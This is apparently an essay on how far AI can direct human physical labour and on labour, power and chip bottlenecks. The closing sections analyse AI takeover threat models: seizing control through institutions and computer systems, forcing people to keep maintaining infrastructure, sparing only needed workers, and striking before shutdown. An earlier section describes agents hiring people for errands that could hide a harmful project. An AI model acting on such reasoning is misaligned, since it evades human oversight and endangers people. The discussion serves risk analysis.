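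But why the best workers are better matters more than the shape of the curve. An AI needs only a sentence to pass on a warehouse picker's knowledge of the shortest route, but it can't pass on a bricklayer's speed, which took years of practice. On an assembly line, the speed of the line limits how fast even the best worker can work.

The best-designed test of novices doing skilled physical work with AI help had discouraging results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The main outcome was completing three linked procedures, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6%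 of the internet-only group managed.

The AI group did better on some tasks, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By contrast, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

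These novices had to know what to ask, and they used models from mid-2025. A system that watches continuously might do much better. LabOS, from a team at Stanford and Princeton, uses smart glasses to follow each step of an experiment and flag mistakes. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training matched experts on one procedure. That result comes from the developers' own laboratories, and the junior scientists were not complete beginners. Systems that watch can also introduce new errors. When researchers preparing another laboratory study tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video, it repeatedly told novices to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

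Older research on augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the wearer sees, is more encouraging. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026) reviews many controlled studies in which augmented reality made assembly and maintenance faster and more accurate than paper or screen instructions. In training, it improved practical skills by about 0.73 standard deviations on average. If output at work improved by the same number of standard deviations, each equal to about 20% of output, it would rise by about 15%. That is far less than the doubling in the tenfold estimate. The comparison is rough, because people in a training study don't differ in the same way as experienced staff. Most of the studies were also small and took place in laboratories.

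Guidance seems to help beginners most. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) compared augmented reality guidance with a paper manual for staff assembling surgical instruments in a simulated operation. The augmented reality guidance cut their average rating of mental demand from 76 to 43 out of 100. It made people faster if they had used the instruments fewer than four times before, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between four and six uses. This suggests that guidance could help novices do skilled jobs, but not that it would double the output of experienced workers.

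Remote expert help has similar limits. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews wore glasses that let a distant doctor see the patient. Across 15 teams, communication broke down less often with the glasses than by radio, but calls took longer than by phone. The doctors sometimes missed what the crew was looking at. The study didn't measure whether patients would have done better.

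### Average firms and the best ones

Organisation is the largest factor in the estimate. Davidson and Hadshar cite three papers in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, and they use a figure of about 3. They stop at two standard deviations because AI can't quickly give every firm better equipment. But top firms also tend to have better machines and workers, so some of the threefold advantage isn't due to organisation, and the part due to better workers is already counted in the worker factor.

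Experiments suggest that advice alone closes little of the productivity gap between firms. In the most relevant one, which predates modern AI, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile plants months of free management consulting. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year, which is a large gain from advice but far smaller than the threefold gap between firms.

AI advice may even widen the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen small businesses in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). They found no clear effect on average, but businesses that were already doing well did about 15% better, and those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because their owners chose and applied the advice differently.

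*Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those startups had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest, which is much closer to the gain Davidson and Hadshar have in mind. However, the gains were concentrated in the top tenth of firms, and a startup can reorganise much more easily than a steelworks. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial AI in American manufacturing lowered productivity at first and raised it only later, with the worst losses at older firms.

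In the Kenyan experiment, owners were free to ignore good advice. An AI that ran the firm would remove that problem, so these results may understate what full AI direction could do. But the owners who make the worst use of advice may also be the slowest to hand over control.

### More workers with the same machines

The last factor, twice as many manual workers, is hard to justify. Even if every digital worker switched to physical work, the American physical workforce would grow by only about half, as calculated earlier. The increase would be smaller in poorer countries, where most people already do physical work. The previous section's ceilings for displaced office workers already include this switch, so multiplying the two gains together would count it twice.

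The estimate also leaves out the machines that these workers would share. In a standard production function where labour earns 60% of income, output is proportional to labour^0.6 if machines and buildings stay fixed. Doubling effective labour then multiplies output by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The table applies this correction to the worker factors.

| Gain in physical output from | Davidson and Hadshar | Half as many workers again, same machines | Same, with gains closer to the experiments |
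|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All together | 12 | 5.8 | 1.6 |

The last column uses the 15% from augmented reality training and the 17% from the Indian plants. It probably understates the effect of future AI, which could give every worker and manager constant expert attention. The middle column still relies on the full claims about workers and organisations, which no experiment supports. A gain of two to four times seems more plausible than ten. That would still be enormous, and it would grow as firms built more machines.

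### Taking orders from software

Any gain depends on people following the instructions. Lee doubted that anyone would tolerate the AI-run society of cameras and earpieces mentioned earlier, and hoped that no one would.

Warehouse workers have tolerated milder versions quite well. In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave half the workers their lists of items to collect through a machine and the other half through a person. The person was secretly following the same algorithm, according to the Olin Business School, where Bai worked. Those who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer and picked about 16 to 18% more efficiently. Since the algorithm was the same, the gain came from how workers felt about the source and not from better planning. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*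 (2025), people managed by AI also accepted lower pay without losing motivation, although some earlier experiments found that AI management demotivated people.

Workers sometimes overrule the software. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers at Alibaba's logistics arm departed from the algorithm's instructions for more than 5.8% of packages, usually by choosing a bigger box. This slowed packing and wasted material. On a building site, where the AI would have less information about the work, some departures would probably be improvements.

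Injuries set a firmer limit on what AI direction can achieve. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones but 77% more less-severe injuries. Workers there described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast. The robots explain part of that speed, so it doesn't show how much direction alone can speed up work. Danish researchers found that headset instructions in warehouses distributed lifting unevenly and raised the risk of back pain for the workers given the heaviest loads. Changing what the software optimises could fix this.

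In a survey of American workers by Equitable Growth (2024), those under more intensive electronic monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe pace and more injuries. The survey can't show that the monitoring caused these problems, since dangerous workplaces may monitor workers more. Chinichian and Palm warn that people concentrating on a headset's overlay can miss a danger outside it, such as a moving machine.

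In the United States, a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 would ban employers from tracking the seconds between a warehouse worker's scans, according to The Nation (2024). An EU directive, which member countries had to put into law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to make decisions such as suspending a delivery rider's account. Neither would stop an AI from telling a plumber which valve to turn. Licensing rules might, since in many places a novice can't legally wire a house, even with expert guidance from an AI.

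### AI agents that hire people

An AI that can pay people itself can direct them without an employer's permission. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. By December it advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

Demand was far smaller. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected every listing that searches of the site returned on one day in May, 980 in all. Of 779 genuine tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman, 48.5% involved physical action. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from 20 account names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.

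The labels are unverified, but the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also told Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that people post most of the listings. A Hungarian artist, for example, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

The listings do show how software checks physical work it can't inspect in person. YeckehZaare found that 37% of tasks required photos, 27% video and 31% proof of the worker's identity. Checking work is also a problem in freelance digital work, but it is harder here because a photo of a finished pipe joint doesn't show whether it will leak.

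*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent can hire people to do anything a human body can do, including driving, carrying things and meeting others in person. The workers might not know what they were contributing to. In Porto, somebody accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without being told why. The task was probably harmless, but someone could split a harmful project into errands that each look just as pointless. An AI trying to keep power stations and chip factories running would need skilled people to turn up reliably for years, which is much harder to arrange through anonymous errands.

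### Replaceable workers and a gain that comes once

Guidance could make skilled workers much easier to replace. In the earlier lift-repair example, training took four years and the workforce took about 11 years to grow 20-fold. If guidance cut training to one year, with two apprentices per mechanic as before, the same growth would take less than three years. If a former accountant with an earpiece could do most of an electrician's work, few electricians would keep the high wages that scarcity brings, and their threats to strike would be less effective. Davidson and Hadshar likewise suggest that pay might become more equal as AI direction made workers more interchangeable.

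People who follow instructions may also never learn the trade. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. Heavy users of the assistant did well however little effort they made, but on a later task without AI, they did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the first one. If physical trades are similar, a firm or government that relied on novices guided by AI would struggle whenever the AI was unavailable, and whoever controlled the AI would gain leverage over the workers and their employer.

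The gain in output also comes only once. After everyone works as well as the best workers and every firm is run as well as the best firms, better instructions can't add much, because people still tire and their number is limited. A robot workforce that doubled every year would match even the tenfold estimate in a little over three years and then keep growing.

Directed labour could also help to develop those robots. The cameras an AI uses to guide plumbers record skilled work in thousands of different houses, and robot training data lacks that variety. LabOS gathers training data while it guides people, and RentAHuman's makers told the startup investor Y Combinator that they were already running data collection tasks for robotics companies. Video alone doesn't capture the forces in a plumber's hands, so these recordings would help robots learn what to do next more than how to grip.

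## Building chips, power and data centres with human labour

Training robots on recordings of skilled work takes compute, and so does running the AI that directs the workers. In 2026 people still did most of the physical work of supplying that compute, from clearing sites to repairing the machines that print the chips, but the supply grew very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that at the end of 2025 the world was running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Compute can therefore grow fast without many robots, but it is much less clear how long human workers could keep up this pace.

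### From an empty site to a running chip

A new AI data centre needs permission to build, a source of power, a building full of electrical and cooling equipment, and chips. Companies work on these in parallel, so the opening date depends on whichever takes longest. GlobeSt (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks by satellite begin operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction starts.

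Many data centre projects run late. Latitude Media reports delays at 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of those due in 2026 could slip. According to Goldman Sachs, only about 72% of data centres due to open within a year have historically opened on time. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects just 50 to 60% of planned capacity to come online over the next two years.

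Electricity is the most common obstacle. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, about 600 gigawatts of proposed American data centres had yet to secure power, while 183 gigawatts had signed agreements with utilities. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The 600-gigawatt figure probably overstates real demand, because developers often apply in several regions for the same project.

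The table shows who does each step and how long it takes. The figures for permits come from Deloitte, and some of the figures for buildings come from the consultancy Chmura. The figures for chip factories come from a plant in Japan owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

| Step | Who does the work | Lead time | Could better planning alone shorten it? |
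|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Engineers, lawyers, officials | Deloitte: months to years | The paperwork, yes; hearings and lawsuits, hardly |
| Grid connection | Line workers, substation crews | Latitude Media: usually over a year after permits | Partly, by finding spare capacity on existing lines |
| Power generation | Turbine makers, welders, pipefitters | Large gas turbines: at least three years in late 2025 | Slightly, because turbine factories are full |
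| Transformers | Coil winders, assemblers, hauliers | Business Report: over three years for those that power plants use | Slightly, through standard designs |
| Building shell | Concrete and steel crews, crane operators | Axios: 12–18 months for a typical project; Chmura: 18–36 months per building | Yes |
| Electrical and cooling fit-out | Electricians, pipefitters, network technicians | Epoch AI: typically 150 days after the roof is on | Partly, by assembling more of it in factories |
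| Chip-factory construction | Cleanroom builders, pipefitters, electricians | TSMC in Japan: 22 months | Partly |
| Tool installation | Specialist technicians from the toolmakers | TSMC in Japan: ten more months before mass production | Partly, if enough specialists exist |
| Chip production | Process engineers, technicians | Several months per batch | Yes, by reducing the share of faulty chips |
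| Maintenance | Electricians, mechanics, equipment engineers | Continuous | Partly, by predicting faults |

Planning helps most where crews wait for one another or where a better design removes a step. According to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 after 122 days, having been told it would take 24 months. The company used an empty appliance factory instead of building a new shell, and brought in mobile gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection. SynMax, which sells monitoring of such projects, reviewed 138 of them and concluded that the construction method affects speed more than the choice of builder does. An AI planner could find many more such shortcuts, although the supply of empty factories near large power lines is limited.

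Better planning can do much less to shorten a three-year wait for a transformer. Some of that wait comes from a labour shortage in transformer manufacturing, where workers still wind the coils of large transformers partly by hand and need years to get good at it. Manufacturers also hesitate to build factories that would stand idle if the boom ended. Robots could ease the labour shortage by winding coils, but manufacturers would still be uncertain about orders in 2032.

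### Too few electricians

Electrical work makes up 45 to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, according to figures from the American electricians' union reported in Fortune (2026). The workers who do it are scarce. AGC (2026), the main association of American contractors, reports that unemployment among construction workers fell to 3.1% in August, the lowest in 26 years of data. In its survey, 88% of respondents said hiring hourly craft workers was at least as hard as a year earlier.

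However, the shortage affects only parts of the construction industry. A rival association, Associated Builders and Contractors, estimated that construction needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026, its lowest estimate since 2021. ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* attributes the fall to weaker demand, although data centres kept drawing in electricians and mechanical workers. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports official figures showing that housebuilding contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November, while those working on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600.

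Electricians' pay has risen, but not dramatically. In early 2026 it was growing by 6.7% a year at nonresidential electrical contractors and 2.6% at residential ones, according to a KPMG analysis that Osmonbekov cites. That was the widest gap since at least 2000. But if electricians had been the main limit on a boom in which new compute more than doubles every year, their pay would probably have risen much faster.

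Developers could afford to pay more. Chmura cites a study that found peak construction employment of 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, so a one-gigawatt site would need up to 2,000. Paying each of them $200,000 a year for two and a half years would cost $1 billion. (IRMI, an insurance research firm, reports that some skilled technicians already earn more than that.) Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. On-site labour is therefore about 2% of the cost, and doubling pay would add another 2%. By contrast, if the hardware loses its value over five years, each month it sits unused for lack of electricians wastes about $500 million.

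Data centres tend to win when they compete with other builders for workers. Across nine trades, an average of 47% of American homebuilders reported worker shortages in September, up from 42% in April 2025. But AGC's chief economist, Ken Simonson, mostly blames the slump in homebuilding on high mortgage rates and house prices, so data centres have probably hurt homebuilding less than the job figures suggest.

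High pay quickly attracts workers from other sites, but training new ones is slow. PwC notes that an apprenticeship takes four years, while the big technology companies want power within 18 months. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that the United States could need about 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030 if AI spreads fast. That is less than 2% of the country's 8.4 million construction jobs, which suggests that the problem is training and location more than a lack of people. The power grid may need even more workers. EnergyNow (2026) cites a need for 207,000 more to build transmission lines and grid connections, and a forecast that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031. Many such estimates come from trade bodies and firms with an interest in the subject, so it makes sense to treat them as rough.

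Finished data centres also need many of the kinds of workers who build them. HR Dive reports that facility managers compete with data-centre builders for electricians and cooling technicians. As more data centres open, maintenance will occupy more of these workers, leaving fewer to build new ones.

### Limits that robots wouldn't remove

Some delays have little to do with labour. Opponents and regulators blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count cited by the University of Florida. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. Latitude Media reports that New York has enacted the first statewide moratorium, which gives regulators up to a year to write rules, but that attempts in several other states have failed. Construction jobs are among the main benefits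 a data centre brings to its neighbours, so replacing the crews with robots might increase opposition.

Finance is more disputed. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and puts the investment required by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites the nearly $50 billion that lenders provided for a building programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But Google or the chipmaker Broadcom conditionally backed most of that debt. In the largest deal, lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on a riskier portion that it did not.

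These views could both be right about different years. Raising tens of billions for one company is much easier than raising trillions for the industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Robots on building sites would hardly ease the financing problem, because most of the money goes on chips. Robots throughout the supply chain might, if they lowered the cost of chips, turbines and transformers.

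### Chips and the machines that make them

The hardest chip component to get has changed several times. An AI chip uses advanced packaging to join logic, which does the calculations, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the scarcer component. All three big memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix.

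Packaging shows how fast companies can clear such a bottleneck using today's workers. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. Logic chips have been easier to obtain because AI used only about 11% of the world's most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025, so AI companies could outbid phone makers instead of waiting for new factories. They can do this only until AI uses all of that capacity, which would be about a ninefold increase in its share, or slightly more than three doublings.

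The machines that print the finest patterns on chips could become the next limit. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. In an interview summarised by 2ooks in *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, the analyst Dylan Patel estimates that ASML makes about 70 a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030. He also estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips requires 3.5 machines, so the roughly 700 that should exist by then could support at most 200 gigawatts. These are one analyst's figures, but growth from 70 to 100 in several years is far slower than the recent growth in compute. More construction workers wouldn't help much, because making the machines depends on rare skills such as polishing mirrors to almost atomic smoothness.

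### What chip workers know

Whether AI could speed up chip-making during a long gap depends partly on what the workers contribute. Lee suspects that much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories.

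Cotra replies that companies would train AI on such knowledge in advance, since automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee also questions whether automating a factory would be worth the money, since it would save the wages of several thousand people but might not make the factory run much faster. In 2024 TSMC expected three factories in Arizona to cost more than $65 billion and employ about 6,000 people. At $150,000 each, those people would cost $0.9 billion a year, while spreading the $65 billion over five years comes to $13 billion a year. Eliminating the whole payroll would therefore be worth about as much as a 7% rise in output. This supports Lee's argument for a single factory.

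Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips that she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but doubts that physical tasks are the constraint. Machines probably already do most of the routine work inside a chip factory, and the remaining workers are often there to repair them, including at night. Robot hands won't help if the obstacle is expertise that is hard to move out of Taiwan.

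TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021. In 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, saying that it couldn't find enough workers skilled at installing the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Production started in late 2024, and at about that time a TSMC executive said the factory produced a slightly higher share of working chips than comparable factories in Taiwan. The shortage of know-how slowed the expansion, but the know-how took only a few years to transfer. The case is weaker evidence about Lee's thought experiment, because the people who had the knowledge were available to teach it.

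A shortage of know-how would probably ease during a long gap even if robots didn't improve. Working out which settings cause a fault is mostly digital work, and chipmaking machines already record enormous amounts of data that an AI could learn from. A person would still have to replace a worn pump, but an AI with knowledge of the machine could guide a less experienced technician through it. TSMC might not let an outside AI company see that data, though, since it is among its most valuable secrets.

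### Robots on building sites

Robots already do a few jobs in this kind of construction. The toolmaker DeWalt reports that a drilling robot it developed with August Robotics made more than 90,000 holes in concrete floors during a pilot for a large cloud company, across ten phases of data-centre construction. Data centres suit such machines because their floors are flat and the same layout repeats from hall to hall. The energy company AES uses a robot called Maximo to lift heavy solar panels into place. When AES introduced it in 2024, Maximo had installed nearly 10 megawatts, and the company was aiming for 100 by 2025. The United States installs tens of gigawatts of solar panels a year, so even the target was well under 1% of annual installations.

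Both robots repeat a single motion thousands of times, like the specialised devices in factories. Connecting cables in a crowded switch room is much harder, so the robots don't yet relieve the shortage of electricians.

### How long a tenfold gain would last

Suppose AI direction made every construction worker ten times as productive, the figure the previous section questioned as an estimate for all physical output. Yearly building could then double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) before labour became the limit again. How long that would take depends on how fast the need for labour grows.

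If the need for labour grew as fast as new computing capacity, about 2.5-fold a year, it would double every nine months. But chips also improve, so each building can hold more computing power. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 1.4-fold a year. Spending would then need to grow by only 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8-fold a year to keep computing capacity growing at its recent rate. If the need for labour grew in line with spending, it would double about every 15 months.

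| Gain in construction productivity | Doublings it allows | Years it lasts, doubling every 9 months | Years it lasts, doubling every 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4 |

Even the tenfold gain would sustain the present growth rate for only two and a half to four years. The more plausible gain of two to four times would sustain it for one or two years. These figures assume that the supply of turbines, transformers and chips could keep pace, which it couldn't in 2026.

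Construction companies could also move workers from other projects. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) projects that data centres will make up 4.5% of American construction in 2030. Raising that to 45% would allow another 3.3 doublings, but the country would have to give up much of its other building, including homes, roads and hospitals. Former office workers would add only about 0.6 of a doubling, even if all of them moved into physical work. After that, growth would depend on the number of workers. Construction employment rose by just 1.5% in the year to August 2026, according to AGC, and at that rate would take 47 years to double.

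Compute would keep growing after labour became the limit again, because companies would still be building ten times as much each year as before. The total would rise steadily instead of doubling repeatedly, unless better chips or robots kept the doubling going.

### Could a shortage of compute prolong the gap?

More compute helps companies develop better AI, which could design better robots, which could then build more power stations and chip factories and so provide more compute. Cotra expects this loop to close fairly quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she predicts that AI will outperform the best human experts at remote tasks in the early 2030s. She thinks it could then use human physical labour to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two those robots could run the factories that make its chips.

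The same loop could also run slowly. If a shortage of electricians and transformers limited compute, AI might improve more slowly, and the robots that could relieve the shortage would arrive later. Epoch AI argues that lead times grow as projects get larger, because companies that once rented a few chips now have to build data centres and expand chip factories. Companies may also prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and check the results at each step, rather than risk a thousandfold increase all at once.

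Better algorithms could keep AI improving even on a fixed amount of compute. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every year, the slow end of Forethought's estimate, while compute grows 2.5-fold a year. "Effective compute", the product of the two, then grows fivefold a year and takes about 4.3 years to rise a thousandfold. If compute stopped growing, the same rise would take ten years, a delay of nearly six. A slowdown in compute growth would cause a shorter delay.

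Recent price falls suggest that better algorithms can contribute a lot to AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware explains part of that. But these figures don't show how much algorithms help in developing new abilities. Researchers also use compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too if the best ideas show their value only in very large experiments. The size of this effect is one of the main disagreements about how fast AI could improve itself.

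There may be plenty of AI agents to do robotics research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. If 1% of the lower figure worked on robotics, 330,000 agents would be designing hands, motors and training methods around the clock. They would still need workshops to build prototypes and physical spaces to test them in, and a 6,000-hour durability test takes about eight months regardless of the number of agents.

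A shortage of compute could also delay the start of the gap, because scarce chips keep the price of AI high. A bottleneck from 2027 to 2030, for instance, might postpone cheap digital work by two years and capable robots by one, which would shorten the gap by a year. A shortage would lengthen the gap if it came after AI had taken over most digital work, or if it delayed robots more than software. Robots could easily be delayed more, because robot factories would compete with data centres for electricians, power connections and chips, and data centres have so far been able to outbid almost everyone.

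## What an AI takeover would still need from human workers

The electricians, pipefitters and chip technicians who limit how fast AI can grow also keep it running. If they all died or stopped work, most data centres would lose power long before their chips wore out. To outlast humanity, an AI would have to replace these workers first, so a long gap probably protects people from deliberate extinction while it lasts. It protects them much less from an AI takeover that leaves them alive, because people under AI control could keep doing the physical work.

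### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines it as a set of AI systems, plus the physical infrastructure they use, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of AGI the year before.

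Such systems would first have to avoid losing electrical power, which means using robots to repair power stations, cooling equipment and buildings. To grow, they could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would need more chips, and would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, print circuits on them and build more power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

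Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. Suppose AI could operate robots well, but people still did most of the maintenance at power stations. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts this situation would last, because she expects companies to automate the production of AI within a couple of years of being able to. Lee is less sure that automating a chip factory would be worth the money, which is a reason to expect a longer delay.

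To be self-sufficient, an AI would need to be able to build a fully automated chip industry before its existing chips failed, but it wouldn't need one on the day people disappeared. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts estimated that a data-centre chip lasts five to seven years.

Electricity is more urgent, since much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. But almost all other demand for power would disappear, so an AI might need only a few working power stations, or some solar panels wired straight to a data centre. If it also had enough robots to maintain them, it might have years to rebuild the rest. The robots are the weak point, because they would wear out while the factories that made their spare parts stood idle. In 2026, few of the world's humanoid robots could do useful work even with technicians nearby.

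### What dependence rules out

Heninger concludes that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself. It might try to work out how to run its whole supply chain alone, but unless it had practised, its survival would depend on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the right workers to help, but they are spread across many countries and companies, and it would need nearly all of them.

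One reader objected that Heninger hadn't tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and had therefore missed obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long that would be.

The argument rules out only one kind of disaster. An AI that must survive to achieve its goals, and that correctly judges how much it depends on people, has no good reason to kill everyone before it can manage without them. Several other disasters remain possible:

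- The AI could take control and keep people working.
- It could kill most people and spare those whose work it needed.
- It could wrongly believe that its robots were good enough.
- It might not care whether it survived. Heninger compares this to murder-suicide. He adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power.
- It might expect people to shut it down soon, and decide that a small chance of survival was better than none.

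Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, also argues that an AI could cause human extinction only if it could operate without people. His team studied whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and concluded that this would be very hard but not impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need this last ability because some people would survive the initial disaster, and the AI would have to act again after society had started to collapse.

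Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could spend decades building the robots it lacked. If that is right, the AI's dependence on people delays extinction but doesn't prevent it, and the most important question is whether people lose control in the first place.

### Gaining control, keeping it and surviving alone

It helps to divide a takeover into three stages, because each needs a very different amount of physical labour.

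| Stage | What the AI must do | Physical work needed | Could people do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining control | Become able to override governments, companies and armies | Perhaps little beyond what people already do | Yes, often without knowing it |
| Keeping control | Keep its power and chips supplied, and stop people from regaining power | A great deal, including feeding and housing the workers | Yes, for as long as they keep working |
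| Surviving without people | Maintain and expand everything alone | All of it | No |

An AI might gain control through money, persuasion or access to computer systems, while people did the physical work. For example, when a police computer shows a warrant for someone's arrest, officers usually make the arrest without asking who entered the warrant. An AI that controlled enough such systems could use existing institutions without needing robots.

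To stay in control, the AI would need workers to keep maintaining its infrastructure. They could strike or sabotage it, but they would have to know what was happening and act together. They would also have a hard time cutting off the AI's power without harming themselves and their neighbours, because the line that supplies a data centre may also supply a hospital.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses in its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that about half of all people would die on average after a takeover, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. One commenter thought it far less likely than Greenblatt did that an AI would care even slightly about keeping humans alive, which would make extinction more likely.

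Greenblatt thinks the main cause of human extinction after an AI takeover would be industrial expansion, as factories and power plants spread until they made the planet uninhabitable. That expansion requires machines that can build machines, so a long gap between cognitive and physical automation would delay it. He adds that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during a transition, which a long gap would lengthen. But he also expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would otherwise find it harder to win. An AI without robots would still need human workers, but it might need only a minority of the population.

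### Karnofsky's case for takeover without robots

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without bodies and without being smarter than people. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to do this and work together.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

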